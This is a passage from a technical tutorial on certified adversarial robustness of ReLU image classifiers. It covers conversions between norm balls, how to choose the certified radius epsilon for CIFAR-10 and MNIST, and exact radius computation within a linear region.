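The first inequality holds because the square of the largest coordinate is one of the terms in the sum of squares. The second holds because the square of the sum of the absolute values equals the sum of squares plus products that are never negative. At equal radius, the L1 ball therefore lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L-infinity ball, so a certificate for a larger ball also holds for the smaller ones.

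In the other direction, a factor of √n appears:

||v||_2 ≤ √n · ||v||_inf and ||v||_1 ≤ √n · ||v||_2.

The first inequality holds because each of the n squared coordinates is at most the square of the coordinate largest in absolute value. The second is Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2, applied to v and the vector of its signs, whose L2 norm is at most √n. An L2 ball of radius epsilon therefore contains the L-infinity ball of radius epsilon/√n, but no larger one with the same center.

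A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 input values, and √3072 is about 55.4, so an L2 certificate of 36/255 implies an L-infinity certificate of only 0.65/255. This is less than one step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An L-infinity certificate implies an L2 certificate of the same radius, but L-infinity radii tend to be small. For example, an L-infinity certificate of 2/255 gives an L2 certificate of 2/255, which is an eighteenth of 36/255.

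The radii satisfy the same inequalities, so rho in L2 is at least rho in L-infinity and at most √n times as large. In the example, the L2 radius of 1 lies between 0.75 and 0.75·√2 ≈ 1.061. How much the distances differ between norms depends on the gradient. On the vertical segment, the gradient has one nonzero coordinate, and all three distances are 1. On the upper ray, both weights have the same size, and the distance grows by a factor of √2 from L-infinity to L2 and again from L2 to L1. A converted certificate must hold in the worst case, so its radius can be far smaller than one proved directly in the desired norm.

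### Combining an L1 and an L-infinity certificate

Suppose there are certificates of radius e1 in L1 and e∞ in L-infinity for the same input, and neither ball contains the other. The class is then constant on the union of the two balls. Croce and Hein prove that the largest L2 ball inside the union has radius

√( e∞² + (e1 - e∞)² / (n - 1) ).

A change outside both the L∞ ball of radius e∞ and the L1 ball of radius e1 must have a coordinate of absolute value at least e∞, and its absolute values must add up to at least e1. The one with the smallest L2 norm has one coordinate equal to e∞ and spreads the remaining e1 - e∞ evenly over the other n - 1 coordinates.

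This L2 radius is larger than either certificate gives alone, though often only slightly. With Croce and Hein's values for CIFAR-10, e1 = 2 and e∞ = 2/255, the L-infinity certificate alone gives an L2 radius of 0.0078, the L1 certificate gives 2/√3072 = 0.0361, and the union gives 0.0368.

The gain is much larger if the class is also constant on the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. The largest L2 ball in the hull has radius

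e1 / √( e1/e∞ - a + a² ),

where a is the fractional part of e1/e∞. When that ratio is a whole number, the formula simplifies to √(e1·e∞). For the CIFAR-10 values the ratio is 255 and the radius is 0.125, more than three times the radius from the union. Unlike the union formula, this one does not contain n. The advantage over the union peaks when e1/e∞ is about √n, where it reaches a factor of about 5.3 for CIFAR-10 images.

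For an affine classifier with two classes, the class is constant on the hull because each class occupies a half-space, and a half-space that contains both balls also contains every segment between them. A ReLU network is affine only within each linear region, so Croce and Hein apply the formula inside the region containing x0. They replace e1 with the L1 distance from x0 to the edge of the region or to the nearest decision hyperplane, whichever is smaller. They replace e∞ with the same quantity measured in L-infinity. In the example, these distances are 0.5 and 0.25, both to a diagonal, and the formula gives √(0.5·0.25) ≈ 0.354, which equals the L2 distance to that diagonal.

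Applying the hull formula to radii for the whole network can overestimate the robust radius. The input (1.8, 1.6) has class 2, and the nearest point of the class 1 region in L2 is the corner (1, 1), a step of (0.8, 0.6) away. The input's radius is 1.4 in L1, 0.8 in L-infinity and 1 in L2. The union formula gives the correct L2 radius, √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The hull formula gives 1.4/1.25 = 1.12, which is too large because the hull extends past the corner into class 1. At x0, where the true radius is 1, the union formula gives 0.79 and the hull formula gives 0.95. Both values are safe, but the hull formula works there only because the class 1 region is convex.

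Croce and Hein built a training method on this result. They added a term to the training loss that pushes region edges and decision hyperplanes away from the training inputs in both L1 and L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, they counted a test image as an error unless a verifier could certify it in all three balls. The error was 64.6% for their network and between 98% and 100% for networks trained with the other methods they compared. However, their network's ordinary test error was much higher than that of a network trained in the usual way, at 47.0% compared with 23.3%.

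### Normalised inputs

Image classifiers commonly normalise their inputs first. For each colour channel, the software subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation s, so a change of v in a pixel value becomes a change of v/s in the normalised value. If a verifier receives only the network after this step, it measures distance in normalised units. Its ball of radius epsilon consists of the pixel changes v with

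(v1/s1)² + ... + (vn/sn)² ≤ epsilon².

In pixel values this is an ellipsoid whose half-axis along coordinate i has length epsilon·s_i. The largest L2 ball inside it has radius epsilon times the smallest s_i. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to compare ellipsoidal certificates with ordinary L2 ones. If every s_i equals s, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius epsilon·s.

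In the example network, suppose the software divides x1 by 0.5 and leaves x2 unchanged, so the normalised coordinates are z1 = 2·x1 and z2 = x2. The input x0 is still (0, 0.5). The vertical segment is now at z1 = 2, a distance of 2 from x0. On the upper ray, the margin is 2 - z1/2 - z2, which is 1.5 at x0 and has a gradient of length √1.25, so the ray is 1.342 from x0. The robustness radius therefore increases from 1 to 1.342, and the nearest counterexample moves from the vertical segment to the upper ray, at (0.3, 1.7) in the original coordinates.

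The classifier has not changed, but in the original inputs the certified region is now an ellipse around x0 with half-axes of 0.671 along x1 and 1.342 along x2. The largest circle inside it has radius 0.671, so reading "certified at 1.342" as a radius in the original inputs would overstate the certified radius by a factor of two. The true radius in those inputs is 1, so the converted radius of 0.671 is also smaller than it could be.

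Both problems disappear if the normalisation is part of the network under verification. It is affine, so one can merge it into the first layer by dividing each input weight by its s_i and adjusting the biases. The ball is then measured in pixel values. The pixel scale matters too, since a radius of 36 on a scale from 0 to 255 is the same as 36/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reasons to use L2

Rotating the axes of the input space, which is different from rotating an image, doesn't change L2 distance. For example, the change (0.3, -0.4) has L2 length 0.5. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the change, it becomes (0.5, 0), which still has L2 length 0.5, but its L1 length falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and its L-infinity length rises from 0.4 to 0.5. This property of L2 is useful when the coordinates have no individual meaning, or when someone wants to describe the same change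 in both pixels and spatial frequencies. It is a weaker reason to choose L2 for raw pixels, because each pixel value has its own allowed range.

The L2 ball also has no corners or edges. Every hyperplane has exactly one nearest point in L2, and the gradient gives its direction. In L1 or L-infinity, a hyperplane may have many nearest points. For example, every point of the upper ray between (0, 2) and (1, 1) is at an L1 distance of 1.5 from x0. However, Jordan and colleagues need quadratic programs for L2, while linear programs are enough for L-infinity.

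Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier by its average output under random noise. Gaussian noise with equal spread in every direction has the same symmetry as the L2 norm, and smoothing with it yields an L2 certificate. Eiras and colleagues describe randomized smoothing as a promising way to certify networks at the scale of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not to the underlying ReLU network.

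L2 balls also make sense for generative models, which turn a short vector of "latent" coordinates z into an image. Users typically draw z from a Gaussian distribution that is symmetric in all directions, like an L2 ball. If the generator is a ReLU network, the generator followed by the classifier is also a ReLU network, with input z, so every earlier definition applies to it. A short step in z might turn or move the object, which changes many pixels at once. A certificate for a ball around z would cover only the images that the generator produces from that ball, so its value depends on how well the generator represents real variation.

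### Distance and human perception

The main objection to all of these norms is that they don't measure how different two pictures look to people. In a CIFAR-sized picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the left changes 32 pixels from 0 to 1 in all three colours. The L2 distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 70 times 36/255, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

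*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes a network that mistook a CIFAR-10 dog for a cat and a horse for a truck after the images were slightly shifted and rotated. The altered images were at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from the originals, where the largest possible distance is 55.43. L2 certificates usually cover much smaller distances. Training against a norm ball doesn't solve this either, since networks trained to resist L-infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations (*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, 2019).

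A much larger ball would also contain images that people see differently. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 99 participants, who labelled CIFAR-10 images in one of three versions. Those who saw the originals labelled 93% correctly. The other two groups saw images altered to fool a network, at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the originals. Accuracy was 89%, not significantly lower, when the altered images stayed similar to the originals in structure, but only 57% when they differed in structure. A classifier that kept its label throughout a ball of radius 6 would therefore often disagree with people.

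*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of slides by Ian Goodfellow, makes a similar point with MNIST. It shows a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2, while a noisy copy of a digit is farther than that from the original. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. In L-infinity, the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3 from the original, while the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart. Goodfellow prefers L-infinity for this reason, but he concedes that other norms can do better in other examples.

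These results are a serious problem for treating an L2 ball as the set of images that look alike, but much less of one for a certificate with a small radius. A distance of 6 is more than 40 times 36/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people may be impossible to fool at lower thresholds. A label change within a distance of 0.14 is a defect, whatever images the ball leaves out. Reducing the radius does not help with the shifted images, because they remain outside the ball. Certifying against shifts requires a separate statement, for example about a range of shifts or a ball in latent space.

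No other measure is obviously better. Sharif and colleagues examined structural similarity (SSIM), a score that usually agrees well with human judgements of image quality and equals 1 for identical images. It was only 0.36 for the slightly transformed horse, but 0.95 for two portraits that differed in whose face they showed. They also warn that combining several flawed measures doesn't automatically remove the flaws, and they recommend testing with human subjects.

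### Ellipsoids and boxes

Another complaint about balls is that they waste information, because the nearest boundary point fixes the radius in every direction, even if the boundary is far away in most of them. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) gives each input coordinate its own limit, which turns an L-infinity cube into a box and an L2 ball into an ellipsoid. It then maximizes the product of the limits, and hence the volume of the region, while still proving that the label stays the same throughout.

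In the example network, an ellipse around x0 with half-axes A along x1 and B along x2 stays in class 1 if A ≤ 1, so that it doesn't cross the vertical segment, and √(A² + B²) ≤ 1.5, so that it doesn't cross the upper ray. The largest such ellipse has A = 1 and B = √1.25 ≈ 1.118. It contains the L2 ball of radius 1 and has 12% more area.

Eiras and colleagues certify such ellipsoids for smoothed classifiers. They call one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's. They also compare volumes using a "proxy radius", the radius of a ball with the same volume, which is √1.118 = 1.057 for the ellipse above. A proxy radius cannot replace the robustness radius, because a region can be long in harmless directions and still very thin in the dangerous one. The method therefore requires the ellipsoid to contain the best L2 ball already found for the same input. *Riemannian data-dependent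 randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (2022) states this requirement as an explicit constraint.

Boxes and ellipsoids centered on x0 still extend equally far in both directions along each axis. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) removes this restriction. Its example is a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 that changes class at 0.5. Around the input 0.3, the largest symmetric safe interval is [0.1, 0.5], while the largest asymmetric one is [0, 0.5].

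Asymmetric limits can allow a much larger box when the boundary lies mostly on one side of x0, as in the example network. The largest symmetric box around x0, even with separate limits for x1 and x2, is the square of half-width 0.75. With asymmetric limits, x2 can range from -1.25 to 1.25, and x1 can range from 0.75 down to any negative number because the class 1 region extends left without bound.

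Finding the best box for a large network takes a lot of computation. In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen repeatedly propose a box, use a precise verifier to find the points in it closest to changing class, and use the gradients at those points to decide where the box can grow. Their boxes had an average diameter 5.1 times that of earlier methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

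All of these regions address the complaint about waste better than the one about perception. Their shape follows the network's decision boundary, so they describe where its label is stable, which may have little to do with which images look the same to a person. They also differ from one input to the next, whereas a fixed ball lets us apply the same test to every input and network.

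## Choosing epsilon

Once the norm is fixed, epsilon determines how much a certificate covers. The right value depends on what may happen to the inputs and on where their true class changes, so the network alone does not determine it. A workable procedure is to translate candidate radii into changes in pixel values, then look for a lower and an upper bound on epsilon. The lower bound is the size of the disturbance that the certificate should cover, and the upper bound is the distance at which the true class starts to change. The choice between them is partly arbitrary, which is a good reason to report results for a range of radii.

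### Converting a radius to grey levels

A grey level is one step on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If epsilon is m/255, a perturbation lies in the ball when the squares of its changes to the pixel values, measured in grey levels, add up to at most m².

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 24/255 gives a total of 576 to spend. One value can change by 24 levels, 576 values can change by one level each, or all 3072 values can change by 0.43 levels. MNIST images have only 784 values, but the usual radii are larger:

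| Dataset and radius | Change to one value | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 24 levels | 0.43 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76 levels | 2.7 levels |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 255 levels | 9.1 levels |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 255 levels | 14.4 levels |

A radius of 1.0 lets one MNIST pixel go from black to white. A radius of 1.58 lets two pixels do so and a third change by 0.7.

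### A floor from noise and rounding

Suppose a camera adds an independent random error, with a standard deviation of one grey level, to each of the 3072 values of a CIFAR-sized image. The squared errors average 1, so their sum is about 3072 and the noise has an L2 length of about √3072 ≈ 55 grey levels, or 55/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. With so many values, this length hardly varies between images.

Rounding to whole levels causes a smaller disturbance than one-level noise. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between -0.5 and 0.5, their average square is 1/12, so the typical length is √(3072/12) = 16 levels. If every value is off by half a level, the length reaches its maximum of 0.5·√3072 ≈ 28 levels. A certificate at 24/255 therefore covers typical rounding errors but not the worst case, and one at 36/255 covers every possible rounding error but not one-level noise.

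A radius far below the floor still gives a valid certificate, but it covers almost nothing. At 2/255, for example, at most four values can change by one level each. Being able to verify such a radius is a poor reason to choose it, though verification tools make it tempting. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) notes that one common family of verifiers works well for small L2 perturbations but can fail completely for larger ones.

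Noise can move an input outside the certified ball without changing its class. Near a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level per value moves the input by about one level in any fixed direction, however many values the image has. The other 3071 directions account for nearly all of the noise's length but bring the input no closer to the boundary. Reaching a boundary 36 levels away takes a move of 36 standard deviations towards it. Even at a distance of 5 levels, the noise crosses the boundary only about three times in ten million.

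The example network shows the same effect on a small scale. The robustness radius at x0 = (0, 0.5) is 1. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both coordinates, the noisy input falls outside the ball of radius 1 around x0 with probability e^(-2), or 13.5%. To reach class 2, it must satisfy at least one of x1 ≥ 1, x1 + x2 ≥ 2 and x1 - x2 ≥ 2. These have probabilities 2.3%, 1.7% and 0.02%, so the class changes at most 4.0% of the time.

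The MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues is consistent with a flat decision boundary, because the random noise that caused no errors had a length of about 2.8, well above the average of about 1.8 for the adversarial changes. If the region with the same label were instead exactly a ball of radius 36/255 around x0, nearly all one-level noise would change the class. Without further information about the boundary, a certificate doesn't establish how the network classifies inputs outside its ball.

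The minimum epsilon therefore depends on the purpose. If the analysis must cover every disturbance up to some length, including the most harmful one, epsilon must be at least that length. If the concern is ordinary random noise, testing the network on random samples is more direct. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) recommend such tests for machinery safety, where the aim is to estimate a probability of failure, and regard adversarial robustness as mainly a security concern. They add that training for one kind of robustness brings only limited improvement in the other.

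### A ceiling from the distance between classes

Let a and b be two inputs to which the network assigns different classes, and let D be the distance between them. If every point on the segment from a to b is an allowed input, their robustness radii satisfy

rho(a) + rho(b) ≤ D.

To prove this, suppose the sum were larger than D. Some point on the segment would then be closer to a than rho(a) and closer to b than rho(b), so it would have both a's class and b's class, which is impossible because the classes differ.

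If two inputs with different classes are a distance D apart, their radii sum to at most D, so at least one radius is at most D/2. In the example network, x0 and (1.5, 0.5) are 1.5 apart and have radii of 1 and 0.5, so the bound is exact. The input (0, 3), which is also in class 2, is 2.5 from x0 and has a radius of 0.71, so the radii sum to 1.71, which is less than the distance. The bound also applies to images, because the box of valid images contains the segment between any two of its points.

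A classifier can be both correct and epsilon-robust at two images of different classes only if epsilon is at most half the distance between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls data r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. It proves that for such data, some classifier is correct everywhere and robust at radius r.

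The proof uses a classifier that computes the distance from x to each class, divides it by r, and picks the class with the smallest result. For an input in class y, the result for y is 0, and every other result is at least 2 because classes are at least 2r apart. Moving the input by at most r changes each result by at most 1, so the result for y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. Class y therefore still wins, apart from a possible tie when the input moves by exactly r. The proof works for any distance metric, including L2. It shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find one or that a network of a given size can represent it.

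Yang and colleagues measured separation only in the L-infinity norm. The closest training images of different classes were 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10, several times the usual L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.031. An L2 distance is at least as large as the L-infinity distance, but this gives only a weak bound for choosing an L2 radius. For CIFAR-10, it shows that robustness is feasible up to half the separation, 0.106 or 27/255, but leaves open whether 36/255 is feasible. Siedel and colleagues use 27/255 as an L-infinity radius for their random tests, reasoning that a suitable classifier could avoid any loss of accuracy at that radius.

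The minimum separation over a dataset is also fragile, because a single bad pair can determine it. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found an image that appeared twice with different labels, so the minimum separation was zero. After they removed three of the 73,257 training images, it rose to 0.094.

Direct L2 measurements allow a much larger epsilon. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) gives 3.24 as the minimum L2 distance between two MNIST digits, presumably of different classes. The 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's slides are 3.21 apart, so the true minimum is slightly lower than 3.24. The two figures may come from different parts of the dataset. L2 balls around the 7 and the 9 overlap once epsilon exceeds half the distance between them, about 1.6.

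*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) reports, for each class, the average L2 distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in another class. On MNIST, this average ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0. On CIFAR-10, it ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. Half the average for deer is about 4.1, which is 29 times an epsilon of 36/255.

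### How many images conflict at a given radius

Counting conflicting pairs of images gives a more informative upper bound than looking only at the closest pair. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) defines two images of different classes as conflicting when they are at most 2·epsilon apart. Their epsilon-balls then share a point, and the classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the images.

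Conflicting pairs that share no image each force a separate error. For two classes with equally weighted images, the minimum number of errors equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen without any two sharing an image. For example, if one 7 conflicts with two 3s, a classifier can avoid errors on both 3s by making one on the 7, so the three images force only one error.

With more classes, three or more balls may share a point even though each image forms only pairwise conflicts in the simpler calculation. The 2023 paper handles this with a linear program. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, it finds the following minimum error rates for any classifier whose inputs an attacker can move by up to epsilon:

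| L2 radius | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 3.0 | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% |

The unavoidable error is small at a radius of 2 but grows quickly after that. Conflicts among three or more images hardly matter at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, including the 3 million three-way conflicts found did not change the lower bound on the error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) reports a similarly small effect at small radii in a sample of 200 MNIST images. Looking at pairs of images is therefore usually enough for a first estimate of the ceiling.

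The full training set gives higher error rates than the smaller sample because more images create more conflicts. A finite dataset therefore tends to make the classes look farther apart than they are. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) likewise cautions that a minimum error of zero on a sample may not hold for the underlying distribution.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. A robust classifier may then exist but be hard to learn. The measured ceiling is best read as a limit that no training method can beat, and trained networks fall far short of it.

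### When the ball contains another true class

If epsilon is too large, the ball includes points whose true class differs from that of x0, and a network that is robust on the ball must misclassify them. Suppose that in the example, the true class changes from 1 to 2 at x1 = 0.8, while the network changes its label at x1 = 1. A certificate for a radius of 0.99 around x0 is valid, but it proves that the network misclassifies (0.9, 0.5). Moving the network's decision boundary to the true one would reduce its robustness radius at x0 to 0.8.

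Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a perturbed input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the network's label has not. They searched for these examples on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting training images of other classes, picking the one closest to a given test image, and moving the test image towards it within a fixed limit. The search did not use any particular network, so they could test many networks on the same images.

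Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unmodified ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Automated changes succeeded on 21 of 100 images at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and on 37 of 100 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, and 88% of these succeeded at 0.4. All the participants gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

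They then tested a network proven to give at least 87% of MNIST test images their correct dataset label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same within balls where the right label changed.

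Data separation alone would not have revealed the problem. The MNIST separation is 0.737, and half of that is 0.37, which is above 0.3, but a change of 0.3 altered what people saw in a fifth of the images. The closest point of another true class may not be in the dataset, especially when the dataset contains only centred, straightened digits. The distance between classes in a dataset is therefore only an upper limit on the ceiling, and people have to look at altered images to find out whether the true ceiling is lower.

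The numbers do not apply directly to L2, where a change of 0.3 to every pixel has a length of 8.4, far more than 1.58. Tramèr and colleagues also made examples by changing a limited number of pixels, and 55 of 100 succeeded with an average of about 26 changed pixels. A change to 26 pixels can have an L2 length of up to 5.1. These experiments are strong evidence against very large balls, but they don't show that a certificate at 1.58 usually covers images whose true digit has changed.

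Results from L2 attacks suggest that images can become ambiguous at similar distances. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) shows MNIST images altered within an L2 radius of 4.5 and says the changes could confuse a human. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that some adversarial images against its robustly trained networks resemble another class. However, its CIFAR-10 examples of this were hand-picked, and randomly chosen adversarial images still needed little visible noise.

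Let epsilon* be the distance from an image to the nearest image of another true class. Choosing epsilon no larger than epsilon* avoids certifying wrong labels, but some images farther away than epsilon*, such as shifted copies, may still have the original class, and the network can misclassify them and still be robust within epsilon. If epsilon is larger than epsilon*, a robust network that labels the original image correctly must mislabel the nearby image of the other class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance function without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since such a function would turn a nearest-neighbour rule into a perfect classifier.

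### Counterexamples that a person would accept

Some unaltered images, such as a badly written 4 that could pass for a 9, have more than one reasonable label. A switch between those labels still counts as a robustness failure.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN returns false positives, which they define as counterexamples where the network's new label is reasonable for the altered image. To avoid judging thousands of images by hand, they used nine other MNIST networks and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. For one network at a radius of 0.03, taken from the L-infinity benchmarks of VNN-COMP, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were false positives. For a CIFAR-10 network, 12 of 615 (2.0%) were, using thirteen networks and a threshold of four.

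Checking these images by hand raised both rates. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, but 44 of the 647 supposed errors were reasonable labels. That leaves 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper's text gives 12.86%. The corrected rate for CIFAR-10 is 5.7%. An L-infinity change of 0.03 on MNIST has an L2 length of at most 0.84, so this kind of ambiguity occurs well inside a ball of radius 1.58.

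Afzal and colleagues propose accepting every label that is reasonable for the original image according to the group of networks, so that the verifier looks only for labels outside that set. This weaker requirement raised the number of certified inputs on the same MNIST network only from 294 to 307 out of roughly 1,000. Once justified label changes no longer counted as counterexamples, the verifier usually found a real error elsewhere in the ball. Ambiguous labels therefore inflate the count of bad counterexamples but explain few of this network's failures.

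Shrinking epsilon for every image would be inefficient, because only particular images are ambiguous. A person can review those images and either exclude them or allow several labels. Lowering epsilon overall makes more sense when perturbations within that radius change the true class of many clear images.

### Where 36/255 and 1.58 come from

The common L2 radii of 36/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1.58 for MNIST both appear in an appendix of Wong and colleagues. They had used L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 0.1, and wanted L2 balls with about the same volume. For n input values, they used the conversion

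epsilon_2 = √(n/π) · epsilon_inf,

which they described as an overapproximation within a constant factor. On MNIST, √(784/π)·0.1 is 1.58, as stated. On CIFAR-10, √(3072/π)·2/255 is 62.5/255, not 36/255. The published value does fit n = 1024, the number of pixels without their three colour channels. Leaving out the channels is therefore the likely explanation, though the paper doesn't give the value of n that it used.

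The exact conversion follows from the two volumes. An L-infinity ball is a cube with side 2·epsilon_inf and volume (2·epsilon_inf)^n. An L2 ball has volume π^(n/2)·epsilon_2^n / Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the volumes equal gives

epsilon_2 = (2/√π) · Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n) · epsilon_inf.

For large n, the equal-volume L2 radius is close to √(2n/(πe))·epsilon_inf, so the simpler conversion is about 16% too large at these sizes. The equal-volume radius is 1.36 for MNIST and 53.7/255 for CIFAR-10. The conventional radius is therefore somewhat too large for its stated purpose on MNIST and a third too small on CIFAR-10.

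Equal volume is a weak reason to choose a radius, so the error matters less. In many dimensions, two shapes can have the same volume and hardly overlap. A random point in the CIFAR-10 cube of half-width 2/255 has a typical L2 length of 2·√(3072/3) = 64 levels. Almost all of the cube therefore lies outside the L2 ball with the same volume.

A certificate for an L-infinity ball doesn't carry over to an L2 ball of equal volume either. In the example network, the input (1.5, 0.5) has a robustness radius of 0.5 in both norms. A circle around this input with the same area as the square of half-width 0.5 has radius 0.564, so it reaches into class 1.

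The conventional radii are still useful for comparing networks if everyone uses the same ones. The CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 is above every rounding error, below typical one-level noise, and far below the distance between classes. The MNIST radius of 1.58 is much larger relative to its dataset. Wong and colleagues note that it is roughly half the minimum distance between digits, so it leaves almost no room below the ceiling. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) instead evaluates networks trained for L2 radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

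### Larger images need larger radii

If we double the width and height of an image by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies, any change to an original pixel appears four times. The squared L2 length of the change is then four times as large, so its length doubles. In general, multiplying both sides by s multiplies the L2 length of the same visible change by s and the number of values n by s². Epsilon therefore has to grow in proportion to √n to allow the same visible change.

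A network can match this growth exactly by averaging each s × s block and then applying the old network to the smaller image. Averaging is affine, so the combined function is still a ReLU network. If a change v to the large image changes the block averages by u, the square of each entry of u is at most the mean of the squares of v's entries in that block, so ||u|| ≤ ||v||/s. Every change smaller than s·rho therefore keeps the label. The radius is exactly s·rho, because taking the nearest class-changing perturbation of the smaller image and copying each pixel's change across the corresponding block gives a class-changing perturbation of that length.

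The same rule applies to the example network, which has fewer inputs. If we record x1 and x2 twice each and average the two copies of each before applying the network, the step (1, 0) that took x0 to the boundary becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), which has length √2. Doubling the number of inputs this way raises the radius from 1 to √2.

For colour images, the floor and the equivalent of 36/255 grow as follows, with all lengths in grey levels:

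| Image size | Typical rounding error | One-level noise | Same visible change as 36 levels at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 55 | 36 |
| 64 × 64 | 32 | 111 | 72 |
| 224 × 224 | 112 | 388 | 252 |

The CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 is too small to cover typical rounding errors at 224 × 224, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. The equivalent radius at that size is 252/255, or about 1. A certificate at radius 1 for a 224 × 224 image therefore covers changes about as visible as one at 36/255 does for a CIFAR-10 image, although the radius is seven times as large.

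The growth rule applies when the certificate must cover the worst change of a given size per pixel. Random noise is a partial exception. Its length grows with √n, but the distance it moves the input in any fixed direction stays the same. If the boundary is also farther away in finer images, as it is in the averaging network, one-level noise becomes less likely to change the class.

The ceiling on epsilon grows with resolution only if the object also gains pixels. Replacing a 10 × 10 pixel object with another that differs by 0.5 in every colour value produces an L2 change of 0.5·√300 ≈ 8.7, however wide the rest of the picture is. Photographing the same scene at twice the resolution doubles the change to 17.3. Adding more background at the old resolution leaves it at 8.7 but increases the total noise. Tramèr and colleagues give two ImageNet examples in which replacing the main object, in one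 case a goldfinch with a pineapple, took L2 changes of only 19 and 22. They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, so the ceiling for such data must be based on the size of the object that determines the class.

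## Computing the exact radius for a small network

Once epsilon is fixed, we need to know whether it is smaller than the robustness radius rho. For a network with a few dozen hidden units, a computer can often find rho exactly, which answers this question for every epsilon. The problem is easy inside a single linear region, because the network is affine there and the decision boundary is flat. It is harder over the whole ball around x0, which may intersect many regions.

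### A safe radius from one region

The home region of x0 is the linear region that contains it. The certificate of Croce and colleagues is the smaller of two distances from x0. The first, d_B, is the distance to the edge of the home region, and the second, d_D, is the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane of the affine formula for that region. Both can be computed from a single run of the network on x0.

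At x0 = (0, 0.5) in the example network, d_B is 0.354 and d_D is 1.061. The true radius is 1, so d_D overestimates it, because the affine formula stops holding at the diagonal and the margin falls faster beyond it. At other inputs, d_D is too small. The input (1.8, 1.6) has radius 1, but it is only 0.8 from the line x1 = 1, which is the decision line of its own region. The nearest point on that line, (1, 1.6), lies in a different region and still has class 2.

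d_D is the exact radius when it is no larger than d_B. The ball of radius d_D stays inside the home region, where the formula holds, so the point on the decision hyperplane nearest the input is on the network's actual decision boundary. For (1.5, 0.5), d_D is 0.5 and d_B, the distance to the nearest diagonal, is 0.707, so one pass through the network is enough to prove that rho is 0.5. An input on the edge of a region gets no certificate, because d_B is zero. The point (0.5, 0.5) is one such input, since it lies on a diagonal, although its radius is also 0.5.

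How often the exact case occurs depends on training. Croce and colleagues report that it covers up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset, for networks they train to have large regions.

### Why searching one region gives an upper bound

Bastani and colleagues use the home region for the opposite purpose. They search it for the nearest input with a different label.

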